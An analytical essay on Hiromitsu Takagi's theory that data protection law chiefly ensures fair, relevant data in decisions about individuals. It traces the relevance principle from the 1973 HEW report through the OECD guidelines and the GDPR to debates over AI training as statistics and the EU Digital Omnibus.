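# Hiromitsu Takagi's theory that data protection law exists to ensure fair decisions about individuals

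## What does Takagi say data protection law protects?

Data protection law governs how companies and public bodies handle data about people. It typically requires them to state why they hold the data, keep it secure, and let people see and correct what is held about them. Hiromitsu Takagi, a Japanese computer security researcher, thinks these rules exist so that organisations that use data to judge people do so accurately and fairly. Others commonly say the rules are meant to keep private matters private, or to give people control over information about themselves.

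Takagi is a senior researcher at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research body in Japan. He developed the theory in a long series of papers in the *Journal of Law and Information System*. The early parts dealt with definitions in the Japanese statute. For example, *個人情報保護から個人データ保護へ* (Takagi, 2018) examined behavioural records tied to a device identifier, which a 2015 reform had failed to bring under the law. In the sixth part, *Towards a Regulation for Personal Data Protection* (2022), Takagi set out to recover the law's purpose from fifty years of Western literature. He was still working on that in the tenth part, *個人情報保護から個人データ保護へ⑽* (2025).

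He has also presented the theory to the Japanese government, and two sets of his slides outline it most compactly. He presented Takagi (2022), *個人データ保護の法目的の観点から導かれる個人データ二次利用の正当性要件について*, to a working group on the reuse of medical data, and Takagi (2025), *データ利活用に対する個人情報保護法の支障と解消*, to a study group on data use in general. The minutes of the study group meeting, the Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Council's *第２回データ利活用制度・システム検討会* (2025), record his spoken explanation.

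Takagi wants to reinterpret Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI). According to the chronology in the Personal Information Protection Commission's *個人情報保護政策に係る検討の視点* (2025), parliament passed the act in 2003 and it took full effect in 2005. The commission (PPC), which enforces the act, was established in 2016. The European Union's counterpart to the APPI is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016. The privacy guidelines issued in 1980 by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, matter just as much to Takagi. The Japanese government has told parliament that the APPI conforms to the guidelines' eight principles. If it does, what the OECD's drafters meant is relevant to interpreting the act.

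Under Article 1 of the APPI, the law aims to protect "the rights and interests of individuals" while taking account of the usefulness of personal information. The article does not list those interests, and Takagi complains that Japanese scholars never worked out what they are. He thinks the statute's title has misled people. In his view, the law protects people from the processing of data, not the information itself. "Data protection" is a technical term from the German *Datenschutz*, which is distinct from *Datensicherheit*, the securing of data against intruders. He would call the field something like "the law of proper data processing".

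### The core interest

Takagi argues that data protection law chiefly protects the appropriateness (適切性, *tekisetsusei*) of evaluations and decisions made about individuals by data processing. A decision here means treating one person differently from others on the basis of an evaluation made from data. It need not be a refusal or a penalty. In 2022 he warned against limiting the concern to "disadvantageous" decisions, because a narrow definition of disadvantage could then narrow the whole concern. He also distinguishes his concept from the GDPR's special article on automated decisions, so a bank clerk who reads a score off a screen and then sets a credit limit has presumably made a decision in Takagi's sense.

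For Takagi, appropriateness covers both accuracy and fairness, each judged by the purpose of the decision. It requires suitable data and suitable logic. Every data item must be relevant to the purpose, in a particular sense that the next section explains, and its content must be as accurate, complete and up to date as the purpose requires. The logic is the formula and criteria that turn the data into a decision.

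Suppose a lender sets a credit limit for each customer. If a customer's file shows a missed payment that the customer actually made, the data are inaccurate. If it shows a debt but omits the repayment, they are incomplete, and if it shows the customer's salary from six years ago, they are out of date. If the lender corrects all of this but its formula counts a single missed payment twice, the credit limit will still be wrong. A theory concerned only with data quality would miss this error, so Takagi needs the second part, but he says much less about it. The 2025 slides give the logic of a decision a single line, and the only direct regulation he places under the core interest is the data quality principle, which is a rule about data.

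### Three layers of interests

Takagi accounts for most of what people recognise as data protection, such as consent boxes, security rules and the right to see one's file, by sorting the interests that the law serves into three layers. The core interest is fair and accurate decisions. The instrumental interests are the rights to see one's data, to have them corrected and to stop their use, which began as ways to secure such decisions and have since become established as interests of their own. The secondary interests are things that the same rules happen to protect. He lists confidentiality, freedom from unwanted marketing, knowing what others hold about oneself, and keeping others out of one's private sphere.

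The familiar rules then become preventive measures, and Takagi derives them one from another. He starts with purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be freely reused for another. The rule is needed because data suitable for one decision may not suit another. A file that is adequate for setting a credit limit may be useless or misleading for choosing a tenant, so reusing it is likely to make the choice of tenant worse. Limits on sharing follow, because once data leave the organisation nobody can be sure what decisions the recipient will use them for, or to whom the recipient will pass them. Security follows from the limits on sharing, because a rule against handing data over would achieve little if the data could leak out.

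The individual's rights rest on a different premise, that the data subject (the person whom the data are about) is well placed to notice a bad decision. Our borrower, for example, knows that she made the payment. She can ask the organisation to correct inaccurate data, or to stop using data that should not be part of the decision at all. The right of access lets her find out which of these to ask for, and organisations must publish the fact that they process data so that she knows there is something to ask about. Takagi is less sure where limits on collection fit. He maintains that the OECD guidelines, despite their reputation, require organisations to obtain data by lawful means but do not really restrict what they may collect.

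Takagi argues that because purpose limitation exists to prevent bad decisions, people have no independent right against the reuse of their data or its sharing without consent. He accuses those who assert such rights of mistaking the means for the end. He would allow both reuse and sharing where the law can guarantee the core interest in some other way. His standard example is statistical processing, which produces aggregate results from data about individuals without using the data to make decisions about them. He regards the APPI's general requirement that businesses obtain consent before sharing personal data with a third party as excessive, and suspects the influence of the rival theory that people have a right to control their own information.

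Takagi ranks confidentiality below decisions, and the main reason he gave at the January 2025 meeting was scope. Nearly anything can be a secret to somebody, so a law built on secrecy has no natural limit to the information it must cover. A law built on decisions is limited to data from which someone could make a decision about an individual. He would therefore use decisions to set the law's scope, and confidentiality would benefit from the protection given to data within it. He also points out that limits on sharing were never absolute, since companies routinely give customer data to outside contractors and the OECD guidelines restrict disclosure only for purposes other than those specified.

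Freedom from marketing fits the same pattern. The rule that stops a shop from passing on its customer list also keeps some advertisers from getting it, but sending someone an unwanted leaflet is not misjudging them. The interest in knowing about oneself is a little different, because in Japanese law the same right of access has two uses. A patient may ask for her medical record to check whether someone has judged her wrongly, or simply because she wants to have it. Takagi blames this overlap for much of the confusion about what the right is for.

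Takagi introduced this ranking at the meeting as his own analysis. The Norwegian legal scholar Jon Bing, one of the writers he relies on most, had listed confidentiality as an interest in its own right, alongside appropriate decisions. In late 2024 the PPC's secretariat asked 11 experts and 17 business, consumer and other organisations about four risks: that others evaluate and sort a person and act on the result, that others contact the person directly, that others learn what the person keeps hidden, and that the person cannot control the data at will. Most replied that all four matter and that policy should balance them, according to the PPC's *「個人情報保護法のいわゆる３年ごと見直しの検討の充実に向けた視点」に関するヒアリングの概要について* (2024). Takagi, by contrast, puts the first risk at the core, counts contact and exposure as secondary, and leaves out lack of control.

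That result shows what interested parties in Japan want from the law, whereas Takagi's claim is largely about what its designers intended. His practical complaint about balancing still needs an answer, because a regulator that treats four aims as equals has no way to decide which data the law covers or which aim should give way when they conflict.

### Which data fall under the law

The scope that follows from the core interest is wider than a secrecy law in one direction and narrower in another.

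It is wider because it covers information of any kind, however trivial or public. Critics of data protection law have long asked why the law should cover facts that anyone can look up. Takagi replies that any fact about an identifiable person, once it becomes an item in a structured set of data, can be used in a decision to which it is irrelevant. A published address is harmless in a directory, but not when a company uses it to sort applicants for a purpose that has nothing to do with addresses.

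It is narrower because Takagi gives "processing" a technical meaning. He takes it from a 1974 vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization, which defined data processing as "the systematic performance of operations upon data". An internal OECD draft of October 1978 referred to that vocabulary, and he infers that the drafters had the technical meaning in mind. Running the same operation over every row of a customer table would then be processing, but typing a letter about someone in a word processor would not, although in everyday speech doing anything with information on a computer counts as processing it.

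In Takagi's theory, personal data are data organised so that an organisation can use them to treat people differently. If an organisation plans to make decisions about individuals, it needs data that distinguish one person from another in order to treat them differently, and the law applies in full. If it plans no such decisions, the law still applies when it or somebody else could use the data to make them, because the preventive rules have to apply before any misuse occurs.

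In Takagi's theory, data protection law does not cover scattered data about people, such as the faces a self-driving car's sensors pick up as it passes or the names in web pages collected to train generative AI, because nobody has arranged these into records for judging the people in them. The law would apply as soon as someone began arranging them that way, though Takagi concedes that the exact starting point is a policy choice.

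Statistical processing is an intermediate case. The source data are still personal data, even after the organisation has replaced names with codes, because someone could still use them to make decisions about individuals. But where the law guarantees that nobody will, Takagi would drop several duties. Correcting one person's record has little point when no decision about that person depends on it, and errors in the data are for the statistician to deal with. He would keep the duty of security and the rules that uphold the guarantee.

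### What is wrong with a leak?

Leaks are a difficult case for this theory, because a leak can upset thousands of people without anyone making a decision about them. Suppose an intruder copies a tutoring company's customer list and posts it online, where strangers read it but nobody uses it to judge any of the customers.

On Takagi's account, the company may still have broken the law. Its duty of security was to keep the data from reaching unknown people who might use them in unknown decisions. If poor safeguards let the data out, the company failed in that duty, whether or not a bad decision followed. Takagi applies the same reasoning to data held only for statistics. He says security remains important even then, because the data might end up being used in a decision somewhere.

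The theory can therefore explain why leaking is a breach of duty, but it has much more trouble explaining the injury. The customers would complain that strangers have read about them, which is a loss of confidentiality, and Takagi counts confidentiality as secondary. The theory also seems to misjudge which leaks are most serious. A leaked table of repayment histories is ideal for other lenders to use in decisions, while a leaked diagnosis that only the patient's neighbours read may not be used in any systematic decision. If the core interest were the only measure, the repayment leak would be more serious, but many patients would disagree.

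Takagi accepts at least part of this. In his 2022 slides he considered whether patients who fear leaks should be able to withdraw their records from medical research databases. He did not object to a special statute allowing this, but he said the purpose of data protection law does not demand it, because that law already requires security good enough to prevent leaks. He has also told the government that the case for an independent regulator arose in the 1970s from the need to police irrelevant data, not from a need to supervise measures against leaks.

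His best defence is that another branch of law already deals with the injury from a leak. Japanese courts treat a leak of personal information as an infringement of the right to privacy, as 千手 (2019) explains in *個人情報の漏えいに基づくプライバシーの侵害と企業の民事責任*, a case note on an October 2017 Supreme Court judgment about a mass leak at a well-known company. The victims in that case brought an ordinary tort claim. Takagi holds that data protection has its own logic, separate from the right to privacy. This is consistent with a division of labour in which the APPI imposes the duty of security and privacy law compensates people whose information leaks. The division is not tidy, though, because the courts at the three levels each reasoned differently about the same leak.

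The defence works, but it explains what is wrong with a leak less directly than the constitutional scholar Tatsuhiko Yamamoto does. Yamamoto starts from a person's choice of whom to share data with, and in *日本における情報プライバシー権と個人データ保護* he treats security as the means of keeping data inside the circle that the person chose. Takagi has to argue from decisions to purpose limitation, then to limits on sharing, and only then to the duty of security. He also needs a different body of law to explain why the people on the list have a grievance of their own.

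## What makes data relevant to a decision, and where does the rule come from?

In Takagi's view, a lender can hold an accurate file on someone and still treat her unfairly because the file contains data that should not affect a credit decision. The relevance principle forbids this by requiring every data item used for a purpose to have a rational connection to that purpose.

Takagi gives the example of a lender that infers a customer's preferred music genre from her music player's playback history and uses it to set her credit limit. He holds that both the genre and the playback history are irrelevant to assessing credit, even if musical taste correlates with ability to repay. He uses "relevant" to mean logically connected to the purpose, rather than useful for prediction. In a phrase he borrows from the UK's data protection regulator, a relevant item "has a rational link" to the purpose.

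An invented example shows how demanding this is for the lender. Two applicants have the same income, the same debts and the same clean repayment record, but one listens mostly to jazz and the other mostly to heavy metal. Among past customers with similar finances, 3% of the jazz listeners defaulted and 6% of the metal listeners. Suppose the lender loses the whole credit limit on each default. It can then expect to lose ¥30,000 on each applicant if it gives the jazz listener a limit of ¥1,000,000 and the metal listener ¥500,000. The lender's arithmetic is correct, but Takagi would still forbid the difference in limits. If the lender has equal numbers of both kinds of customer and wants to keep its average loss at ¥30,000, it must now give everyone about ¥667,000, so treating the metal listener fairly leaves the jazz listener with less credit.

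The objection to using a borrower's taste for metal must rest on its lack of a direct link to repayment. Borrowers repay loans out of their income, whereas liking metal doesn't change how much money they have. The objection can't just be that the lender holds other people's defaults against the metal listener, when 94 in 100 customers like her repaid. Most people on low incomes also repay their loans, and lenders may still ask about income.

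### From "pertinence" to "relevance"

The oldest source Takagi builds on is *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), a report by a committee advising the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW). The committee began hearing evidence about computerised records in 1972 and heard from more than 100 witnesses. The report is best known for five short principles of fair information practice, none of which mentions relevance. The closest is that organisations must make sure data are reliable for their intended use. Takagi thinks later readers overlooked the relevance requirement because it was not among the five.

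It appears further down in a list of detailed safeguards, where the committee told organisations to maintain data with the "accuracy, completeness, timeliness, and pertinence" needed to make accurate and fair determinations about a person's qualifications, character, rights, opportunities or benefits. The committee also wanted people to be able to contest the pertinence as well as the accuracy of data about them.

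The committee wrote a separate list of safeguards for systems used only for statistics and research. That list doesn't require data to be accurate or pertinent, and it includes no right of correction. This is good evidence for Takagi's theory, because the committee required pertinent data only where somebody might use the data to make a decision about a person.

Congress replaced "pertinence" with "relevance" in the Privacy Act of 1974. The Act requires federal agencies to keep the records they use in a determination accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough "to assure fairness to the individual in the determination". The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted this provision in *Jane Doe, Appellant, v. United States of America, et al* (1987), a dispute over an investigator's report.

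Paul Sieghart, whom Takagi regards as a leading figure behind the UK's 1984 Data Protection Act, put the idea more plainly in *Privacy and Computers* (1976). As Takagi renders the passage, a system poses little risk to privacy if it uses the right data for the right purpose and gives the right information only to the right people. To be right, data had to be accurate, complete and relevant. For Sieghart, relevance depended on time as well as subject, so a fact that was once relevant to a decision could become irrelevant with age.

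Jon Bing, who was in Norway's delegation at the OECD, gave the fullest theoretical account, first in 1979 and again in *The Council of Europe Convention and the OECD Guidelines on Data Protection* (Bing, 1984). The later paper compares two international instruments of 1980, the OECD guidelines and the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, Convention 108. Bing described an interest in "adequacy", meaning that a person wants whoever decides about her to have all the relevant data and none that are irrelevant, misleading or out of date. He noted that both instruments require the data in a file to be relevant but do not require the file to include everything relevant.

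The wording then passed into the EU's 1995 data protection directive and from there into the GDPR. Takagi compared these texts in the seventh part of his series, and the table below draws on his comparison.

| Text | Year | Term used | Relevant to what? | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEW | 1973 | pertinence | determinations about a person | accuracy, completeness, timeliness |
| US Privacy Act | 1974 | relevance | determinations about a person | accuracy, timeliness, completeness |
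| Sieghart | 1976 | relevant | the purpose of the system | accurate, complete, timely |
| Bing | 1979, 1984 | relevant | decisions that may affect a person | accurate, up to date |
| OECD guidelines | 1980 | relevant | purposes of use | accurate, complete, up to date |
| Convention 108 | 1980 | relevant | specified purposes | adequate, not excessive, accurate, up to date |
| EU directive | 1995 | relevant | purposes of processing | adequate, not excessive, accurate, up to date |
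| GDPR | 2016 | relevant | purposes of processing | adequate, limited to what is necessary, accurate, up to date |
| Japanese laws | 1988, 2003 | none | – | public bodies: true to the facts, only where necessary; businesses: accurate, up to date |

Relevance appears in every row except the last. The fourth column gives Takagi less support, because the American texts tie relevance to a determination about a person, while the four international and European texts tie it to "purposes". A purpose, such as sending a newsletter, need not involve a decision about anyone. Takagi can reply that the later drafters adopted the aim of the American rule along with the rule itself, but the rule's wording does not show this.

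### A translation and a label

Japan's government says the APPI conforms to the OECD guidelines, yet the relevance requirement is missing from Japanese law. Takagi points to a translation of the guidelines by JIPDEC, a Japanese foundation that promotes the digital economy. The English principle requires data to be "relevant to the purposes for which they are to be used", but JIPDEC's translation says that organisations should use personal data within the scope of the purpose of use.

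In the music case, a lender that announces credit assessment as its purpose and then uses playback histories to assess credit complies with the Japanese sentence, because it has stayed within its purpose, but violates the English one.

Takagi is right about the mistranslation, but it cannot explain the gap in the statutes. JIPDEC was translating the OECD's 2013 revision of the guidelines, which came after parliament had passed the laws of 1988 and 2003. The mistranslation may have kept later readers from noticing the gap. The gap must have another cause, perhaps an earlier translation or the habit of reading only HEW's five principles.

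The requirement survived in Europe, but Takagi objects to its name. Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary", under the label "data minimisation". In *Digital Omnibus, Scope and Relevance*, an English blog post that he had ChatGPT draft under his direction, Takagi (2025) argues that the label turns a rule about the suitability of data into a rule about their volume. A lender that stored only each customer's favourite genre would hold very little data but still break the rule. Adequacy can also require more data, for instance when a lender would otherwise refuse someone based on incomplete income records. In a Japanese afterword, he traces the label to a German mistranslation during the drafting of the GDPR.

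Despite the label, the word "relevant" is still in the binding text, and a regulator could enforce it tomorrow. But Takagi can fairly claim that people have stopped paying attention to it. His evidence is the dispute over the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR that the European Commission proposed in 2025. He found that the Commission and its critics at the campaign group noyb argued about how much data the law should cover, and hardly ever about which data an organisation may take into account in a decision.

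### Irrelevant data as discrimination

Takagi equates basing decisions on irrelevant data with discrimination. He uses the word to mean distinguishing between people on an unreasonable ground, not hatred of a group or stigma. He takes the structure of this idea from constitutional law.

A statute sorts citizens into classes by some characteristic, for some purpose. Under the traditional "rational basis" test in US constitutional law, a court asks whether the purpose is legitimate and whether the classification is rationally related to it. Takagi also quotes a Japanese textbook by Shigenori Matsui, who says equality requires the characteristic to match the purpose. Takagi then replaces the legislature with an organisation that processes data, such as a lender. The lender sorts customers instead of citizens. Its purpose is to assess credit, and the characteristic it uses is a data item such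 as musical genre.

This explains why he sees no need for a special list of sensitive data. If discrimination means using an irrelevant item, any item can be used to discriminate, even shoe size. Convention 108 instead gave extra protection to six kinds of data, among them racial origin, political opinions and health. The OECD guidelines have no such list. Takagi reports that the US delegation repeatedly argued that the need for protection comes from how people use information, not from what kind it is. Bing gives this some support by quoting the guidelines' explanatory memorandum, which sets out both positions and associates the American privacy legislation with the view that data become sensitive through their context and use.

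However, Takagi cannot derive his distinction between correlation and a rational link from the constitutional parallel. American courts apply the rational basis test leniently and often accept a generalisation that is true only on average. A lender relying on default rates of 3% and 6% would have a respectable argument under that test. Those courts are much stricter about classifications by race, so the kind of characteristic does matter in the law Takagi borrows from.

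Equality law may also require an organisation to hold data that it must not use in its decisions. The Privacy Protection Study Commission's *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* (1977), a report to President Carter on record keeping across American life, raised the problem that a lender accused of discriminating by race or sex could hardly show otherwise unless it had recorded its applicants' race and sex. Takagi's theory can handle this, since checking for bias is a separate purpose to which race and sex are relevant. But the lender then needs a safeguard to keep this data out of its lending decisions, and the relevance principle does not supply one.

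The comparison with state power works best when the state makes the decision. Koichi Hasegawa (2024), in *Significance of “the Principle of Relevance” in the Personal Information Protection System*, argued that the principle resembles what Japanese scholars and courts already say about administrative procedure, and he proposed legal measures for applying it in public bodies. So the idea has roots in Japanese law even though the data protection statutes leave it out. Relevance is also easier to judge in public bodies. When a welfare office decides on a benefit, a statute sets out the benefit's purpose and a court can compare the data with the statute, whereas a private lender writes its own statement of purpose.

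### Who decides what is relevant?

In 1984, Bing recognised the problem with letting organisations define their own purposes. The OECD guidelines require data to be relevant to the purposes an organisation states, but do not limit which purposes it may state. Under the guidelines alone, our lender could declare that it wants to offer larger credit limits to jazz lovers, and genre would become relevant. Convention 108 requires a "legitimate" purpose, which Bing took to mean one connected with the organisation's actual business. He also asked who should decide whether data are relevant, but gave no answer. He remarked that such problems explain why the law had only partly implemented the interest in adequacy.

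American cases suggest that courts may not set a demanding standard. A separate provision of the Privacy Act restricts agencies to information that is "relevant and necessary" to their work. In a 1998 case summarised in the Department of Justice's *Agency Requirements*, a court took the test to be whether types of information are germane to the agency's statutory mission. In 1983 another court held that a record of an unsubstantiated criminal allegation against a federal agent met the standard. An agency's mission is far broader than a particular decision, so almost anything in a personnel file will be germane to it.

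Takagi wants a regulator to judge whether data is relevant to a decision. He cites the Privacy Protection Study Commission, which in 1977 recommended a government body that could find an item of information irrelevant or unnecessary to a decision. The commission was more hesitant than this citation suggests. The opening chapter of its report supported such bodies only in some areas and called government interference in flows of information a last resort. The commission preferred that people be told in advance what an organisation would ask, and that each person weigh the trade-off "within his own scheme of values".

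Some factors predict well for reasons nobody knows. Takagi's test excludes them because the lender has only a correlation. If a researcher later finds the reason, the factor presumably becomes relevant, although nothing about the borrowers has changed. Reasons are also easy to invent. The lender might say that metal fans spend too much on concerts. If any plausible story counts as a rational link, the test excludes almost nothing, but requiring a proven mechanism may exclude factors that most people consider fair.

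One possible solution, which Takagi's slides do not offer, is to require the lender to use the factor that explains the defaults. If metal fans default because of what they spend on concerts, then the relevant data is that spending. Genre is only a proxy for it, and a lender that relies on genre will misjudge every metal fan who stays at home. This requirement would deal with most convenient explanations, since a lender that believed its own explanation could measure the spending. It would not justify using a predictor that nobody can explain, but on Takagi's view perhaps such a predictor should not be used.

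The commission had already raised this problem in 1977, when it described "point scoring", then a new way of judging credit applications, which merged everything the lender knew about an applicant into one number. It asked how a law written for decisions based on one or two items could apply to a score in which no single item was visible.

### Fair decisions, or several aims at once?

The sources leave little doubt that relevance began as a rule about fair decisions. They are mixed on Takagi's larger claim that data protection law as a whole exists to ensure fair decisions.

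In 1977 the Privacy Protection Study Commission set three aims for privacy policy: to minimise intrusiveness, to maximise fairness, and to give legal force to people's expectations of confidentiality. It devoted the most space to fairness, writing that fairness in a sense subsumed the principles of 1973 and 1974 and that the vast majority of its recommendations related to fairness directly or indirectly. But it added the other two aims because it thought fairness was not enough. It reasoned that someone who cared only about fair treatment should logically want organisations to record as much about him as possible, to protect him against a mistaken judgement. Yet people object to some questions as nobody's business but their own, and the commission treated this as an objection to intrusion.

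Takagi treats the two objections as one, using "none of your business" in his 2025 post to mean "irrelevant". The music example is persuasive partly because of this. A reader may object to the lender's conduct because the credit limit is unfair or because a bank looked through her playlists, and she could still object to the second even if the bank never used what it found.

Bing is the writer closest to Takagi. He called his approach "decision-oriented" and wrote that adequacy is "perhaps the most important" interest under it. He also treated openness as a precondition for enforcing the other interests, much as Takagi treats the right of access. But Bing contrasted this approach with the conventional one, which centred on privacy. He adopted it from a Norwegian research programme because he needed a framework for comparing the two instruments and could find no agreed definition of data protection.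 His article therefore shows that a well-placed contemporary could read the instruments as Takagi does, but it is weak evidence that their drafters had the same purpose in mind.

The guidelines' preamble states a different purpose from the one Takagi proposes. In the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council Concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980), the member countries declared a common interest in "protecting privacy and individual liberties" and in reconciling privacy with the free flow of information. Takagi can answer that "privacy" was used loosely at the time, and Bing agrees that data protection in both instruments meant more than keeping intimate facts secret. Sieghart, too, spoke of risks to privacy when describing the quality of data. Yet Sieghart's formula also required that information reach only the right people, which is a rule about confidentiality.

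HEW's committee is the hardest of these sources to explain by a single purpose. Its third principle would let people stop their information from being reused without their consent. The committee applied a version of that rule even to systems used only for statistics, although it had dropped the pertinence requirement for them. Takagi would call this a precaution, and the committee did say it wanted to guard against unforeseen uses. But it was also concerned that individuals were losing control over how information about them was used. When people trade some privacy for a service, the committee wrote, both sides should take part in setting the terms.

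## How would the relevance principle govern AI that judges people?

A company that selects staff with AI first trains a model on personal data about past workers, then enters an applicant's details into the model to get a score. Takagi treats the first step as statistical processing and applies the relevance principle only to the second.

Suppose a retail chain wants to predict which applicants will stay for at least a year. Its files on 20,000 current and former employees list their experience, test results, commuting time, hobbies and length of stay. In training, an algorithm adjusts numerical weights until they fit the lengths of stay. In Takagi's view, the chain may include hobbies at this stage because there is no decision yet for them to be relevant or irrelevant to. But it must not use the training files to make decisions about the people in them. A manager who looked up someone's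 training record before choosing whom to promote would break that condition.

When a woman then applies for a job, the chain enters her details and the model gives her a 71% chance of staying. Every category of data behind that figure now needs a rational link to the purpose of the decision. Experience, test results and commuting time probably have one. If her enthusiasm for fishing changed the score, the chain has used irrelevant data, however well fishing predicts how long employees stay.

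In practice, the rule for the second stage will also affect how the model is built in the first. A model built with a hobbies column needs an entry there for each applicant, so a chain that may not consult hobbies has to build a model without that column or give every applicant the same entry. Takagi accepts that a model's weights may reflect features irrelevant to a decision, and objects only when the organisation uses such features to decide about someone.

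### Does training count as statistics?

Under the GDPR, an organisation reusing data for a new purpose must normally check that this purpose is compatible with the original one. The regulation presumes that statistics and scientific research are compatible purposes. If training is statistics, the chain can build its model from personnel files without that check, but France's data protection authority, CNIL, says training is not statistics.

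CNIL's *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024) says that an organisation has a statistical purpose only if it produces aggregated data as an end, "for themselves". It may calculate, publish or share the results, but its purpose may not be to take later decisions, "individual or collective". Someone who trains a model wants a working model, so the statistics are only a means. Under CNIL's guidance, the chain could still reuse the data if it passed the compatibility test, which considers such things as employees' reasonable expectations and the possible consequences for them, or if it qualified as doing scientific research. It needs no compatibility test if it told employees about the training when it collected their data. CNIL also accepts that a model is statistical, and its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* calls a model "a statistical representation"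 of its training database.

Takagi (2026), in *CNIL's Misunderstanding of "Statistical Purposes" under the GDPR*, replies that under this test a census would no longer count as statistics once a government used it to plan roads. He relies on Recommendation (97) 18, a non-binding text on statistics from the Council of Europe, the organisation behind Convention 108. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Memorandum Recommendation No.R (97) 18* (1997) supports him: "Statistical knowledge is not an end in itself." The drafters distinguished general decisions, such as laws and vaccination campaigns, from individual ones, such as admission or pay, and allowed personal data collected for statistics to serve only general decisions. They wrote that the threat came from people diverting the underlying data to other uses, not from statistical processing as such.

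They also explained that the duty to keep data accurate exists to prevent decisions about people based on false data, so it does not apply to purely statistical work. That purpose is very close to Takagi's own account of what data protection law is for.

Takagi traces CNIL's mistake to Recital 162, an explanatory passage in the GDPR. The 1995 directive had called for safeguards against using "the data" in decisions about a particular individual, but Recital 162 excludes using "this result or the personal data". Read literally, this would stop a bank from comparing an applicant's income with a published average. Takagi found the passage missing from a Council text of 20 November 2015 and present in one of 15 December, but found no sign that the drafters wanted to change the rule. He reads the passage as an explanation of why the law favours statistics, and thinks CNIL has mistaken it for a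 definition.

Takagi's argument about "for themselves" is the stronger one, and CNIL's later advice supports it. In *Bac à sable « IA et services publics »* (2025), which collects its advice to three public-sector AI projects, CNIL considered sensors that the Paris transport operator RATP wanted to install. It accepted some uses as statistical because their aim was to produce and use anonymous statistics, and the consequences did not directly target the passengers measured. This is close to the Council of Europe's distinction. CNIL refused to classify uses as statistical where a measurement immediately triggers an alert or closes a platform, and Takagi agrees with that refusal.

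A hiring model is a harder case than a census because the chain builds it to make individual decisions. The Council of Europe's drafters wrote that a statistical purpose excludes using "the information obtained" for decisions about a specific individual. That could mean the answers people gave, as Takagi's argument requires, or the results. If it means the results, the wording of Recital 162 did not arise by accident in 2015. The drafters also required data used for statistics to be adequate, relevant and not excessive, although they left the choice of method to statisticians. Takagi's best counterexample is "scales of assessment", which the drafters list among general decisions. A tax office applies a scale to each taxpayer, but drawing up the scale is a general decision. The weights in a hiring model are likewise a rule for turning facts about any applicant into a result.

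In 2023 the Japanese legal scholar Masahiro Sogabe raised a related doubt, that organisations may use trained parameters to evaluate individuals, whereas they don't necessarily use statistics that way. Takagi answers that people routinely judge individuals against averages. An average or a model can produce a judgement only when someone supplies data about the person, and the relevance principle governs those data.

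He also argues that CNIL's position protects nobody, since a company can train the same model on another legal basis and "only the paperwork changes". This goes too far, because an organisation can fail the compatibility test, and CNIL notes that the rules for statistics allow organisations, under certain conditions, to exclude people's right to object. An employee who did not want her file used for training could therefore lose protection if Takagi's view were adopted. To defend that result, he would have to say that she has no independent interest in refusing.

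### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, raised similar questions. The Commission wanted to define personal data from the standpoint of whoever holds them, so coded records might not count as personal data for a company that cannot identify the people in them. It also wanted to recognise AI development and operation as a legitimate interest and allow some sensitive data in AI systems.

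Takagi responded in his December 2025 post. He disclosed that he had rejected a draft of it by Claude, asked ChatGPT to start again, and pointed out what was missing until he was satisfied. He also used both systems for the February post. The posts' wording is therefore weak evidence of his exact views, but he chose the arguments and published them as his own.

In the post, Takagi argues that the Commission and noyb both make the mistake of treating AI development as a single activity. He separates "treatment AI", which organisations use to decide how to treat particular people, from generative AI trained on web text. The proposal would have developers remove sensitive data from their training sets where possible. A lender can do this by deleting a column from its customer table, but a developer with billions of web pages has no such column, and it is unclear whether it should delete a sentence,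 a paragraph or a whole document. The proposal would also do little to stop a lender from using irrelevant data once its model was in operation. Takagi would put training under the existing rules for statistics, with no special exception for AI, and enforce relevance when organisations use the model.

He also proposes a three-part test for when the law should apply in full:

1. An organisation carries out a systematic series of operations on structured data.
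2. The results feed into decisions that affect people's legal or social position, such as decisions about credit, jobs, insurance or benefits, or are reasonably likely to.
3. The data could realistically reach other decisions to which they would be irrelevant.

The retail chain meets all three conditions. Takagi thinks that training a chatbot on scattered web text may fail the first and third.

He agrees with noyb that the Commission's change to the definition of personal data is dangerous, but for a different reason. Suppose a company records customers' musical tastes under code numbers and says it cannot identify anyone. Under the new definition it could treat the records as non-personal, so purpose limitation would not apply, and it could keep, copy and sell them. Years later it moves into lending, links the codes to names and finds that taste predicts repayment. The records are now personal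 data, but the company never had to commit to a purpose when it collected them. The relevance principle would still forbid it from setting credit limits by taste. But a regulator would have to catch the company doing so, and by then the records might have spread to other lenders.

The three-part test is ambiguous about whether all three conditions are necessary. In this example, the company collects the records for market research and isn't planning a decision about any customer, so the second condition may not hold. If all three conditions were necessary, the test would exclude the data that worry Takagi. It works better if the second condition triggers the relevance principle and the third separately triggers purpose limitation. His explanation of the third condition suggests this reading, since he wants limits on reuse to apply as soon as data are collected.

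The EU's data protection authorities also rejected the new definition, in a joint opinion adopted in February 2026. These authorities are the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. According to Privacy World's *Towards a contextual concept of personal data under the GDPR* (2026), the Commission had presented its definition as following a recent court ruling, *EDPS v SRB*. The EDPB and EDPS said in a press release on the opinion that the definition went well beyond the case law.

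In their press release *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EDPB and EDPS also opposed letting the Commission decide which coded data are no longer personal. They saw no need for a special clause on AI and legitimate interest, because the GDPR already allows companies to rely on that basis in some cases. They welcomed the aim of an exception for sensitive data that remain incidentally in AI systems, provided the law set clearer limits. Takagi would agree with much of this, but the press release does not discuss whether data are relevant to decisions.

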